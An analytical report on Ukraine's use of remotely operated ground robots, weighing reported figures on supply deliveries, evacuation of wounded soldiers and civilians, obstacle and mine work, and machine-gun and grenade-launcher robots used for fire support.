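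The brigade's robot commander, "Shorokh", told Kyiv Post that his machines delivered ten tonnes to forward positions in a typical week, and up to 370 tonnes a month across the brigade. Ten tonnes a week is about 43 a month, so both figures can be right only if the larger one comes from an exceptional month or includes deliveries further behind the front. Even then, 370 tonnes looks high, because it would take 1,850 loads of 200 kilograms, and the ministry counted just over 2,900 missions in the whole country in November 2025. NV cites a Brave1 figure of almost 300 tonnes for all ground robots in October 2025, less than Shorokh's maximum for one brigade.

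Militarnyi reports supply deliveries of up to 40 tonnes a week, or roughly 170 tonnes a month, for the 3rd Assault Brigade, enough to support five battalions. But this total includes cargo flown by heavy Vampire multirotor drones.

Elsewhere the amounts are much smaller. Militarnyi reports 20 to 25 tonnes a month for the Azov Brigade, equivalent to 100 to 125 loads of 200 kilograms. In the 95th Brigade, a single robot nicknamed "Kolobok" carried about three tonnes in two weeks, equivalent to about one such load a day, before an FPV drone burned it out.

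Militarnyi also mentions an unnamed air assault brigade that transports 10 to 12 tonnes a month, about 80% of its supplies to the front line. The figure appears in a passage about ground robots, but Militarnyi does not say that they carried all of it. *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones*, Euromaidan Press' English retelling, says only that the brigade used "drones". Aerial drones could have carried some of the supplies, since Achilles flew almost as much to the positions around Kupiansk. If ground robots did carry everything, they needed only 50 to 60 full loads a month, or about two a day.

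If 10 to 12 tonnes is 80% of what the air assault brigade sent to the front line, its total was 12.5 to 15 tonnes a month. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots alone moved 200 tonnes in one month, more than 13 times as much. Brigades don't differ that much in size, so the air assault brigade was probably counting only what reached its most forward positions.

### What share of supplies goes by robot

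In May 2026, Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) stated that Ukrainian ground robots "now handle roughly 80 percent of front-line logistics", without naming a unit or giving a total. Commanders who give similar percentages are nearly always talking about part of the army, although this sentence, read on its own, seems to describe all of it. In November 2026, for example, EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reported an estimate for one army corps. A commander quoted by NV (2026) in August said that robots did all the supply work in combat zones.

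| Share | Who gave it | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Colonel Anatolii Kulykivskyi (Lowy Institute) | The 3rd Assault Brigade's front-line logistics |
| 80% in summer, 50% in worse weather | "Makar" of NC13 (Militarnyi) | The same brigade's logistics |
| About 80% | Unnamed operators (Militarnyi) | One air assault brigade's supplies to the front line, possibly including aerial deliveries |
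| Up to 80% | Yurii Poritskyi (NV) | Robot missions, not supplies |
| About 80% | Battalion commander Andrii Kupriianov (EconoTimes) | The Third Army Corps' front-line logistics, including moving the wounded |
| Up to 90% | Bidochko | Deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment |
| 100% | "Dozor", a robot commander in the Rubizh Brigade (NV) | Supply and evacuation in "combat zones" |

Poritskyi's 80% means that four out of five robot missions are supply runs. It doesn't measure how much of the army's supplies robots carry, which could be only a tiny part. Pavlov's figure of about 95% is also a share of robot missions, but only for his own unit.

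Kupriianov's estimate is the broadest, because it covers a corps, which contains several brigades. But he commands a battalion in one of them, the 125th, and may not see figures for the rest. The corps also includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the army's heaviest users of robots, so the corps's share is a poor guide to other units. The 21st Regiment's 90% is even less typical, because it is a specialist drone unit.

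Kyiv Post wrote that Shorokh's battalion may have been the first to supply a whole brigade's front-line units using only ground robots. That claim conflicts with Kulykivskyi's 70% figure, Makar's figures and the inclusion of Vampires in Militarnyi's total.

None of these claims includes a figure for the total tonnage the army needs, so any army-wide percentage is a guess. If each of the 31,398 missions in October 2026 had carried 200 kilograms, the robots would have moved about 6,300 tonnes. The true amount was probably lower, because many missions were to evacuate wounded soldiers and others carried partial loads. Calculating the robots' share would also require knowing how much went forward by air, in vehicles and on soldiers' backs.

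"Front-line logistics" in these claims appears to mean the last stretch, from the launch site to the position. The Khartiia run began with an hour on the road in a pick-up, and other vehicles had already brought the supplies to that point. Even a brigade that reached 100% would still need trucks, drivers and people to load the robots.

On 18 April 2026, after meeting ground-robot manufacturers, Fedorov set the ministry's goal of having "robotic systems" perform 100% of front-line logistics, according to Military Times. That term could include aerial drones, which would make the goal more realistic. Makar said the ground robots' share fell from 80% to 50% because wet ground was harder to cross and his unit was short of machines. If mud and shortages can reduce the share that much in a well-equipped brigade, other brigades will need aircraft or people for part of the year.

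There are also too few robots. A company commander in Khartiia known as "Mathematician" said in August that finding enough of them for supply work was his biggest problem. His unit was converting robots built to carry machine guns into cargo carriers, so it had to turn down some fire-support missions. Dozor said the conversion takes about two hours. In April, Pavlov told Koval that none of the robots the state had bought in 2025 were left in stock, and that his unit was getting most of its machines through charities and sponsors.

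### Laying wire

On 21 October 2026, Ukraine's Ground Forces published photographs of a 16th Support Brigade robot putting up wire obstacles in open country. A sloped frame on its back holds a large coil of wire, which unrolls as the robot moves forward (Kamińska, 2026, *Ukraine turns to ground robots for one of the battlefield’s deadliest tasks*). The robot has six wheels (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*).

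In a statement carried by Укрінформ, the Ground Forces said the robot places the barriers "самостійно" ("independently" or "by itself") while an operator controls it from a safe distance. Given the operator's role, the word almost certainly means that no engineer has to walk beside the robot and handle the coil, rather than that the robot decides where the wire should go.

Wire slows infantry and keeps them in the open longer, where drones can find them. But it has to go in front of the defenders, so a robot laying it must drive slowly across ground the Russians are watching, whereas a supply robot approaches from the rear and can stop at a dugout. A 3rd Assault Brigade soldier called Dima told Asia Times that his unit uses robots to lay both concertina wire, which comes in large barbed coils, and MZP, a tangle of thin wire that is hard to see in grass. "But it's tough," he said, describing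 how Russian FPV drones all go for a robot as soon as it appears.

The photographs from the 16th Brigade show that a robot can lay wire, but not how often it finishes the job under attack, so Dima's account is a useful check on them. The robot still has a clear advantage over the old method, because the drones that attack it would otherwise have attacked a team of engineers.

### Laying and clearing mines

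The 3rd Assault Brigade has a separate unit for engineering robots. Its deputy commander, Severin Yurchik, told Kyiv Post that large robots lay mines and small ones clear Russian mines, either by pushing them off the road or by setting them off and blowing up with them. A robot with a big hook on the front can drag barbed wire out of the way. Robots also deliver charges to destroy a bridge or a stretch of road. He said the robots go ahead to clear a path whenever soldiers have to cross open ground.

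This clearance is meant to get troops through quickly. Mines at the side of the road can still explode, so it does not make the land safe for the people who will live there later.

The 7th Air Assault Corps (2025) also listed mine-laying and route clearance among its robots' jobs in August 2025. UNITED24 Media groups both with combat missions rather than with supply and evacuation, so the ministry's monthly totals may leave them out.

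Building obstacles is probably a small share of the robots' work. If 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, that leaves only about 3% for laying wire and mines and everything else. Pavlov told Koval that mining, demining and setting up obstacles would come next, once units had fully integrated the robots and built the infrastructure to operate and maintain them.

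## Evacuating the wounded

A robot that has delivered water and ammunition to a position can carry a wounded soldier back. The Third Army Corps evacuated more than 600 wounded by robot in its first year on the Lyman front, according to Kohanets in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. It ran more than 18,000 robot missions that year, or roughly 30 for each soldier evacuated. At that rate, the army's 171,253 missions from January to October 2026 would have evacuated about 5,700 people, but this is only a rough guide because units differ a great deal. The National Guard's Liubart Brigade, near Dobropillia, had evacuated about 30 wounded in 2026 by October and called evacuation its robot unit's biggest challenge, according to Радіо Свобода's *Ми за цей рік евакуювали близько 30 поранених* (2026).

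### Why the wounded wait

*Leveraging Federated Satellite Systems for Unmanned Medical Evacuation on the Battlefield* gives the usual time limits for military medical evacuation: one hour for life-threatening injuries, four hours for severe injuries that do not threaten life, and 24 hours for the rest. Colonel Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, said the army has lost the "golden hour", the period in which treatment is most likely to save a badly injured person. In The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine*, he said drones now cause almost all the injuries he sees.

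Vehicles can often get no closer than 10 to 20 kilometres to the most forward positions, according to the Kyiv Independent. Someone has to carry the wounded soldier to the vehicle, and a slow stretcher party lets a Russian drone pilot hit several people at once. Some of the wounded set out alone. Surovyi, a 40-year-old with a leg wound, spent five days crawling through scrub and hiding in ditches before he reached safety, Reuters reported in *'Five days to get out'* (2025).

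The rest of the wounded have to wait. In Eugene's company in the 92nd Assault Brigade, the average wait is a week and the longest about a month, according to *Unmanned Ground Vehicles Step In Where Medics Can't on Ukraine's Frontlines*. "Electric", a drone expert in the 93rd Brigade, spoke of weeks and even months in Euromaidan Press' *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation*. These are soldiers' estimates, and they mostly cover people whose bleeding someone managed to stop. A robot that needs hours to arrive cannot help the others. Most combat deaths still happen before any medical treatment, chiefly from uncontrolled bleeding, according to *Integrative Rehabilitation for War-Related Polytrauma*.

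### From the call to the handover

Treatment therefore starts at the position. When private "Spartak" stepped on a mine, medics used video or radio to guide his comrades in packing his wounds, and the 1st Separate Medical Battalion sent a robot only after that, according to ArmyInform's *Rescue of Private "Spartak"* (2026). Near Dobropillia in autumn 2026, a wounded guardsman needed more than a litre of blood, delivered by drone, before he could travel. His unit then moved him by monowheel (a one-wheeled carrier) and by robot for 14 kilometres, Vivdych (2026) writes in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*.

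In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, Maksym Shtrul, a company commander in the medical battalion, described the team behind such a mission. One specialist prepares the mission and the route. A medic keeps in touch with the wounded soldier and helps prepare them for loading. The operators drive and watch the control link, and engineers stand by in case the robot gets stuck or breaks.

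Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire* follows one evacuation by the 57th Brigade near Vovchansk. The crew went out in bad weather because snow, rain and fog keep many drones on the ground. A pick-up carried the robot off-road to its launch point and broke down soon afterwards. From a control point, Serhii, a former infantryman, steered the robot round craters and debris for hours. Late in the evening it reached its first stop, where soldiers unloaded food. It then went on to the wounded man. Once he was stable enough to move, soldiers laid him on the platform under a blanket. In the middle of the night the robot reached another pick-up, which took the man at full speed to a stabilisation point, a medical post that prepares patients for hospital.

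The operation took nearly 12 hours. Major Serhii Pavlyshyn, the battalion commander, said an evacuation can take 15 to 20 hours, not counting preparation, and that operators sometimes go almost two days on only two or three hours' sleep.

A wounded person who can walk may be able to climb aboard a robot alone, but comrades usually have to lift anyone who cannot. When the 47th Brigade brought out three men on one robot, one could not move, another could walk only with support, and the third, lightly injured, coordinated the evacuation. Rain and fog hid the robot but forced the operators to steer by coordinates, according to ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026). Ihor Fedirko, head of the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, told UNITED24 Media that some evacuation robots now have mechanical arms to lift people who cannot move. Such arms would be most useful to a wounded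 soldier who is alone.

Loading the wounded exposes people to drones, just as unloading supplies does. In the Kharkiv region, four soldiers of the Khartiia Corps were going to meet a supply robot when a Russian drone struck, according to Censor.NET's *Three wounded Khartiia fighters evacuated overnight by UGV operators in Kharkiv region*. An operator known as "Pingvin" finished one evacuation that night and immediately began another.

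### Distances, times and outcomes

Dignitas Fund, a charity that trains robot operators, says a 19-year-old operator brought a soldier out across 30 kilometres of snow and frozen ground in six hours, and that the soldier survived. The story is hard to check because the charity, which promotes ground robots, names neither the unit nor the place.

Operation GVER, in autumn 2025, is better documented. A soldier had lain for 33 days in a settlement under Russian control, and six attempts to reach him had failed. *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025) reports that a robot called the Maul rescued him on the seventh attempt, although it hit an anti-personnel mine on the way in and drove the last 37 of its 64 kilometres on a damaged wheel. The President of Ukraine described the rescue in an evening address. *Robot rescue*, in the British Army magazine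 Soldier, places the man about 30 kilometres behind Russian lines, but the magazine probably confused that distance with the length of the route, which was 32 kilometres each way and had to start on Ukrainian-held ground.

Distance alone doesn't predict well how long a trip will take. In June 2026 the 110th Brigade needed 15 hours to cover 56 kilometres, according to Konyk (2026) in *Ground drones travel 56 km to evacuate two wounded Ukrainian soldiers*. That averages under 4 km/h, against nearly 11 for the Maul. In ArmyInform's *One for three* (2025), the 33rd Brigade describes an operation of more than ten hours in which one of its Termits delivered equipment and brought out three wounded men on one charge. One of the men walked towards the pick-up point himself.

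| Operation | Distance | Time | Evacuated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVER, autumn 2025 | 64 km | 5 h 58 min | 1 | Haladei |
| "Skittles", November 2025 | 84 km in two runs | Nearly 7 h | 2 | UNITED24 Media |
| 33rd Brigade, December 2025 | – | Over 10 h | 3 | ArmyInform |
| "Spartak", early 2026 | – | 5 h 15 min | 1 | ArmyInform |
| 57th Brigade, early 2026 | – | Nearly 12 h | 1 | Ukrinform |
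| 110th Brigade, June 2026 | 56 km | 15 h | 2 | Konyk |
| Near Dobropillia, autumn 2026 | 14 km by robot | – | 1 | Vivdych |
| Dignitas Fund's case, undated | 30 km | 6 h | 1 | Dignitas Fund |

The table omits one well-known rescue because its figures are suspect. In January 2026 the medical battalion announced that it had evacuated a soldier of the 53rd Brigade on the 11th attempt. *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt* (Levytska, 2026) and *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (ArmyInform, 2026) both give a distance of 64 kilometres and a time of 5 hours 58 minutes, the same as for GVER. These look like two separate rescues, because the number of attempts and the soldier's injury differ, and the speeds differ slightly. Somebody probably copied the distance and time from one announcement to the other.

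Robots have also brought out soldiers who were stuck at the front for months. According to Ukrinform's *AFU scales up use of drones and ground robots*, Major Andrii Kovalyov of the General Staff described two men who stayed at a position for about 150 to 180 days, instead of the planned two months, before a robot evacuated them. He didn't name them or say that they were wounded. They may be Oleksandr Tishaiev and Oleksandr Aliksieienko, who got out after 165 days on the Zaporizhzhia front, by their own account in *One front-line position, two soldiers, 165 days* (Hodunova, 2025).

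A soldier named Vladyslav spent even longer, 275 days, at a position in Vovchansk, and could barely move by the end. On the fourth attempt to evacuate him, the robot slid into a snow-covered crater, and mortar crews from nearby positions had to come out and push it free, according to Militarnyi's *After 275 Days on Position, Soldier Evacuated from Vovchansk by Ground Drone*. Militarnyi reports that this attempt began on 17 December 2025 and that the Russians were about ten metres from Vladyslav. Ukrinform reports that it began in January and that they were a few dozen metres away.

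### Civilians

On 25 April 2026, a robot evacuated 77-year-old Antonina Horuzha, who was struggling to leave on her own, from the grey zone near Lyman, where she had lived for 53 years. Operators from the 3rd Army Corps and its Cerberus robot unit carried out the rescue with reconnaissance drones overhead, according to Developments Today's *Ground robots are becoming a larger part of Ukraine's war effort*. The crew had attached a piece of blanket with the words "grandma, sit down" to the robot so she would know it had come to help. "I thought I wouldn't make it," she told the BBC, as Wilkins (2026) recounts in *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*. Neither report gives the distance or duration of the evacuation.

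In October a police special-purpose regiment used a robot to evacuate a critically ill man from a village near the front in the Kharkiv region, according to Обʼєктив's *НРК евакуював тяжкохворого чоловіка з прифронтового села Харківщини* (2026). Robots do not always carry the civilians they help evacuate. When paratroopers helped an elderly woman leave the Pokrovsk sector in May, the robot carried her belongings while she walked several kilometres beside soldiers, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Unveils Upgraded Vepr Ground Robot for Evacuation, Logistics and Demining*.

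### When the robot does not get through

Units publish videos of successful rescues, and most failures become known only when an account of a success mentions earlier attempts. GVER, the 53rd Brigade's rescue and Vladyslav's rescue took a total of 22 attempts to bring out three men, and units lost eight robots in the first two. Those were unusually hard cases. Nobody publishes the cases in which the soldier died before an attempt succeeded, so the videos, like the ministry's monthly counts, can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

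One failed robot evacuation did become public, because the soldiers' company commander completed it himself. In August 2026, a drone strike badly wounded two soldiers of the 475th Assault Regiment, and a second drone knocked out the robot on its way to them. Euromaidan Press' *A Russian drone knocked out an evacuation robot* reports that the commander, Vladyslav Polskyi, drove into the kill zone in an unarmoured pick-up, without body armour, and brought both men back. The footage came from the Joint Forces Group, which presented it as a story about loyalty between commanders and soldiers.

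Other robots failed with people on board. In Vovchansk, Pavlyshyn's crew collected two lost infantrymen, and a Russian drone that had apparently followed them began dropping munitions. The armour protected the men, but a fragment pierced a battery and set the robot on fire. The crew drove the burning robot as far as they could, and the infantrymen survived. On an earlier mission by the medical battalion, a drone's second strike hit a robot carrying a wounded man, and soldiers from a neighbouring unit had to collect him, Levytska writes.

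Shtrul said about 15 FPV drones, along with artillery, attacked one robot as it crossed open ground. He thinks the Russians try to hit anything that moves rather than systematically hunting evacuation robots. A robot can survive a hit. RBC-Ukraine reported that an FPV drone struck a robot carrying two paratroopers, one in critical condition, near Pokrovsk in February 2026. *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that one man got off safely and the robot still delivered both to the evacuation point.

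### What the wounded ride in

Most of the wounded travel on cargo robots. Andrei Kushniarou, commander of the 108th Battalion "Da Vinci Wolves", told Euromaidan Press that someone with a leg wound has to lie in a metal box too short to stretch out in, wearing a body-armour vest, with no way to keep the leg raised. Someone lying on their back may choke if they vomit. Two of Kushniarou's soldiers are too big for the box.

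The upgraded Vepr, which the Defence Ministry presented on 3 June 2026, can carry one or two wounded or 350 kilograms of cargo. It is 136 centimetres long, shorter than almost any adult, so a person can lie flat on it only if the platform extends beyond the body of the vehicle. It has a top speed of 7.5 km/h and a range of nearly 40 kilometres, so it can drive for at least five hours on a full charge.

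An armoured capsule gives more protection. The Maul carries a coffin-shaped capsule on a chassis derived from a quad bike, and has a combustion engine and a stated top speed of 70 km/h. It costs 1–1.5 million hryvnias (about $24,000–$36,000). *First Medical Battalion releases footage showing how armoured capsule saved defender* (Hubina, 2025) describes a capsule protecting a wounded man from an FPV drone, and the battalion reported the same after an attack during "Skittles". The evidence is encouraging, but it comes largely from one battalion, which Soldier says came up with the idea for the Maul.

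The Murakha CaseEvak, a newer model, has a steel capsule with heating, ventilation, cameras, two-way audio and a door the wounded person can open from inside, according to its maker in Euromaidan Press' *This Ukrainian 344-kg armored capsule keeps wounded soldier in constant contact*. The capsule weighs 344 kilograms, more than a TERMIT can carry by UNITED24 Media's figure, and the maker had to fit stronger motors and larger batteries. Olexiy Severyn, whose company makes the Ravlyk, worries about claustrophobia. A window would help but would also be a weak point in a strike.

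Electric would rather use cargo robots than a special ambulance robot. A cargo robot runs every day, so its crew knows that it works, and he cares most that it can get there and back. According to *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026), the National Guard's 2nd Shostka Regiment showed a much larger robot in November 2026. It is the size of a car and can haul 1.5 tonnes or carry three casualties at once. It should give the wounded more room to lie down, but it will be harder to hide.

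Aircraft may take over some of this work. Kushniarou and Electric were sceptical of a six-rotor drone with a stretcher that Ukrainian forces tested in the spring, because heavy bomber drones last only about ten flights. But crews completed at least four aerial evacuations in October, three of them in the Kharkiv region, according to MediaPort's *Сідає на полі така махіна* (2026).

### What nobody can treat on the way

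No medic rides on the robot. Shtrul said treatment during the journey is limited, and the robot may have to stop near another Ukrainian position if the patient needs immediate care. A medic can calm the patient over an audio link and hear if they are getting worse, but cannot clear an airway or stop new bleeding.

Long evacuations are risky for casualties with tourniquets, which stop bleeding by cutting off a limb's blood supply. Muscle without blood begins to die within hours. *Early Anti-Rhabdomyolysis Infusion Therapy Before Tourniquet Release* cites data from 2014 to 2022 on 2,496 casualties whose tourniquets stayed on for 50 to 380 minutes. A six-hour (360-minute) robot journey is close to the top of that range, even without the wait and the robot's trip out. The study links infusions given before the tourniquet comes off with less kidney injury and fewer amputations and deaths, but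 nobody on a robot can start an infusion.

Driving over craters and ruts shakes the patient, which can aggravate injuries. Good suspension reduces this but makes the robot more expensive and complex. Cold is also a danger, because people who have lost blood cool quickly and cold blood clots poorly. In winter, a patient on an open platform may have only one blanket for protection, as happened near Vovchansk.

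If the control link fails, a patient who cannot walk is stuck in the open. Pingvin said his second fear, after enemy fire, was that the robot would stop working "in the middle of the field with our comrades onboard". Crews can prepare to some extent. Shtrul's operators, for example, move the robot into cover when they expect link problems.

Rima, a medic in Ukraine's International Legion, told Small Wars Journal (2025) that nine times out of ten she faces mass casualties, while most robots carry only one or two wounded, so someone has to decide who goes first. *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield* found no clinical guidelines for looking after casualties whom medics don't expect to save, and long waits leave more of that care to fellow soldiers. *Building a resilient battlefield medical system for future high-tech warfare* rates unmanned casualty transport as a "mid-term" technology,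 behind equipment that is nearly ready to deploy. Ukrainian units use it anyway because the alternative is often a longer wait.

### Robots and armoured ambulances

Ukr Armo Tech, a Ukrainian company that makes both robots and armoured vehicles, argues that robots complement armour but cannot replace it. *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the shortage of armoured medical vehicles at 80%. The company stands to profit if buyers accept its argument and fill that gap. But there is a good medical case for an armoured ambulance, because it has room for a medic to treat the patient on the move.

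Humeniuk called evacuation from the battlefield in any armoured vehicle, medical or otherwise, "practically impossible". Shtrul added that robots are harder to spot than larger vehicles. In Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line*, Colonel Maksym Golubok, commander of the Khartiia Brigade, said that robots should eventually replace people completely in evacuation.

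Much of the disagreement disappears when the two parts of the journey are considered separately. Nearest the front, the surgeon's objection is hard to answer, and a shortage of ambulances does not explain why so few go there. Further back, the patient still has to be transferred to a vehicle, which in Vovchansk was an ordinary pick-up. Russian forces also attack medical vehicles and stabilisation points, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's frontline is place where humans can't survive alone*, so armour and a medic would be most useful from that transfer onwards.

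## Armed robots and fire support

The TERMIT, which takes supplies forward and brings back the wounded, can also carry weapons. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, lists three: a 7.62-millimetre machine gun, the heavier 12.7-millimetre Browning M2, and the Mk 19, an automatic launcher for 40-millimetre grenades. Tencore, the maker, delivers some robots with a remote weapon station fitted. Units sometimes add their own, and co-founder Roman Tkachenko said he sees videos of Tencore robots carrying a different station from the one the company supplied.

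### How many robots carry weapons

Maksym Vasylchenko, director of the robot manufacturer Tencore, expected the army to need around 40,000 robots in 2026, with 10 to 15% of them (4,000 to 6,000) armed, according to Audacy's *Ukraine deploys armed ground robots against Russian forces*. DroneXL (2026) traces this forecast to a BBC News report of 7 March.

In July, Tkachenko told the defence publisher Janes that "a very small number" of Tencore's robots were in combat roles compared with logistics, though combat missions were increasing every month. Tencore had delivered more than 4,000 robots by then. Vasylchenko was predicting orders and Tkachenko was describing use, so both may be right, but Tkachenko's answer suggests that the armed share at the front was below 10%.

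Crews also switch robots between jobs. Bohdan ("Khimik"), a sergeant in the 5th Assault Brigade's robot company, told 24 Канал that soldiers can quickly take the turret off a combat robot and use the robot for evacuation. Khartiia similarly turned some of its gun robots into cargo carriers. It is also unclear whether Vasylchenko's 10 to 15% includes one-way attack robots, which have no gun. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, combat makes up 2% of robot tasks, which suggests that armed robots do an even smaller share of the work.

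### From target to shot

On a remote weapon station, electric motors turn and tilt the gun and an electric trigger fires it. The gun stays almost unchanged, which makes it easier to swap, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026).

The pilot of a camera drone may spot soldiers moving along a tree line and tell the robot's crew where to look. The crew can also find them with the robot's own camera, helped by software that picks out movement and heat. The operator turns the weapon station towards the target, zooms in and decides whether the people on the screen are Russian soldiers. On more advanced stations, a computer adjusts the aim for distance, wind, type of ammunition and the target's movement. The operator then fires, and the crew watches the aerial video to see where the rounds land and correct the next burst.

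Delay affects shooting as well as driving. With a half-second delay, a soldier running at four metres a second moves two metres before the gun responds. It is much easier to hit people who are lying down or coming along a path the gun already covers.

A machine gun generally needs a clear line to its target, but a grenade launcher can fire from behind cover, over a wood or a rise. When it does, the operator cannot see the target through the robot's camera, so the computer needs the robot's exact position and heading. At one kilometre, an error of one degree in direction makes the grenades land about 17 metres to one side of the target. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the stations combine four or five sensors, including compasses, gyroscopes and satellite-navigation antennas, and find their position by other means if Russian forces jam GPS.

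The operator decides whether to fire, which DroneXL describes as a deliberate choice rather than a technical limitation. "Afghan", deputy commander of a tank battalion in the 33rd Mechanised Brigade, told the BBC that the reason is that a robot can misidentify someone or attack a civilian. With grenade launchers, however, the operator can store 10 to 15 targets or mark the edges of a wood, according to Zinkevych ("Makar"), the commander of NC13. If infantry moves there, the turret will "independently engage targets" across it in a zigzag. A person chooses the area in advance, but it is unclear from Makar's description whether anyone approves each burst.

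Learning to use the weapon takes less time than learning the whole job. Poritskyi, who runs DevDroid, told 24 Канал in *Один остановил 20 пехотинцев* that the company's instructors train crews in one or two days, mainly on setting up the station and aligning the gun with its sights. Khimik said training new recruits takes three weeks to a month and a half. Poritskyi's shorter figure probably covers soldiers who already know how to drive a robot and fight.

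### What can stop the gun

A Droid with a Browning carries 420 rounds, according to Mezha's *The military showed how the Ukrainian Droid ground drone*. The gun can fire roughly 500 rounds a minute, so continuous fire would use up the load in about 50 seconds. The robot must then drive back or wait for a soldier to reload it. The Liut, a four-wheeled robot with a lighter M240 machine gun, carries 550 rounds, according to Mezha's *The 33rd Brigade showed the UGV "Lyut" with a machine gun*. Grenade launchers are even harder to keep supplied, because no automatic way to change their ammunition boxes is widely available.

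A jammed round can disable a robot's gun even when plenty of ammunition is left. A soldier beside the gun could clear the jam by hand, but the operator may be ten kilometres away, so crews prepare the weapon carefully before a mission. Ukrainska Pravda reports that some Ukrainian robots now have a remote reloading system to reduce the risk.

Recoil is another problem, especially on a light robot. A Browning needs a stronger turret and stiff dampers. The Mk 19 grenade launcher weighs 35.2 kilograms, almost twice as much as the Soviet-designed AGS-17, and either can shake a light robot enough to spoil the aim. Makar said no grenade-launcher station on the market can compensate for the vibration while the robot is moving, so the crew has to stop it to shoot accurately.

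The operator also sees only a narrow area through a zoomed-in sight. A view ten degrees wide, for example, covers a strip less than 90 metres across at a distance of 500 metres. Soldiers can walk past unseen on either side, which is another reason crews want a drone overhead.

The noise of firing gives away the robot's position to Russian drone pilots and artillery crews. Poritskyi saw the noise as an advantage, saying that Russian soldiers who hear a heavy machine gun assume an armoured vehicle is nearby, and that Ukrainian troops had intercepted a radio call reporting "large armoured vehicles". Mathematician, the Khartiia commander, said armed robots work one to two kilometres from Russian positions and that fibre-optic FPV drones are the main threat to them. Crews usually keep large armed robots dug in at the second or third line, because one parked in the open would not survive long.

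Only five of 13 robot manufacturers passed a live-fire test run by the 3rd Assault Brigade and the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research organisation.

### Fire support in practice

Fire support is shooting that helps other soldiers or drone crews do their job. A machine gun can do this without hitting anyone, by making attacking infantry lie down, which stops their advance and makes them easier targets for drones. NC13's machine-gun robot did this alongside attack drones in the joint operation that "Bar", the deputy commander, described to Reuters. The Jerusalem Post quotes him calling the combination "a wonderful recipe", but he didn't say how many Russians were there or how many the gun hit.

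The 42nd Mechanised Brigade reports a similar case from the Novopavlivka sector last winter. Russian infantry was moving through a tree line in fog when a Liut drove out and pinned them down with a Belgian FN MAG machine gun. Artillery and FPV drones then ended the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*. Even in this company, the robots mostly do logistics.

The robot said to have stopped about 20 infantrymen also had help from FPV drones. Poritskyi, whose company makes the robot, told 24 Канал that one unit used a Browning-armed version against 20 men trying to storm Ukrainian positions beyond a tree line. He said the gun stopped them and kept them from scattering while the drones attacked. According to him, 20 was the largest number such a robot had held back, and the supreme commander's headquarters heard a report of it in early 2026. He did not name the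 unit or the place, but his account of the robot's role is much like those from NC13 and the 42nd Brigade. It is also more modest than the article's headline, which credits one robot alone.

Poritskyi's other story is harder to believe. He said that after reconnaissance saw 20 Russians heading for a multi-storey concrete building, a unit drove a robot up to it and fired 400 rounds, almost a full load, and Ukrainian infantry then found 19 dead inside. A heavy machine gun can shoot through some walls, but killing 19 out of 20 people this way would be extraordinary, and the only source is Poritskyi, who heads the company that sells the robot.

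Robots can also wait in ambush. In February 2026 the 32nd Mechanised Brigade placed one beside a route that Russian infantry used near Pokrovsk, and the robot killed two soldiers, according to Militarnyi's *UGV Eliminates Russian Infantry During Ambush Near Pokrovsk*. RBC-Ukraine's *'War of robots'* (2026) reports that the brigade released a video and told the outlet it sends such robots where infantry would struggle to go.

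In March, a unit called Disney Squad used a Droid TW 7.62, which has a lighter machine gun than the TW 12.7. The crew first destroyed two Russian drones waiting in ambush by a road, then killed one infantryman and wounded another. Russian artillery shelled the robot's position before the next group attacked, but the robot survived and its fire drove them back. The account in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian ground robot survives artillery strike and helps repel Russian assault* (2026) comes from DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer. It shows how quickly a gun can attract return fire, which DevDroid had less reason to exaggerate than the number of Russians killed.

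Covering Ukrainian infantry in an attack takes more planning. Makar described an operation with two one-way attack robots, a robot with an Mk 19 and an evacuation robot. One attack robot blew up the Russian position before the assault began. The other crossed the field alongside the infantry and drove at a target when the soldiers gave its coordinates. Meanwhile, the Mk 19 covered the soldiers in the open until it ran out of grenades. Artillery fire still killed one soldier, and the evacuation robot brought back the body. Makar's account is more credible than most because it includes this death.

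Officers are still learning to plan such operations. Mathematician told Ukrainska Pravda that headquarters sometimes send armed robots into action without considering what the machines can do, and that commanders need a robot specialist to adjust the task.

### The fight with the MT-LB

The best-known fight between a ground robot and an armoured vehicle took place in late 2025, when the 5th Assault Brigade was testing a robot armed with a Browning machine gun at the front. Its operator saw an MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet-designed tracked carrier, heading for Ukrainian positions and opened fire at close range, according to Militarnyi's *5th Brigade’s UGV Shot Down a Russian MT-LB at Close Range*. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Machine-Gun Ground Drone Ambushes Russian MT-LB in Point-Blank Assault, Video* adds that it was night and that the crew let the carrier pass, moved the robot and kept firing.

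The gun was powerful enough to penetrate an MT-LB, which has about 7 millimetres of armour on its sides and 14 at the front. An armour-piercing Browning round can go through 20 to 25 millimetres of steel at 500 metres. A Telegram channel published the video on 30 November, but neither Militarnyi nor Khomenko could confirm any casualties.

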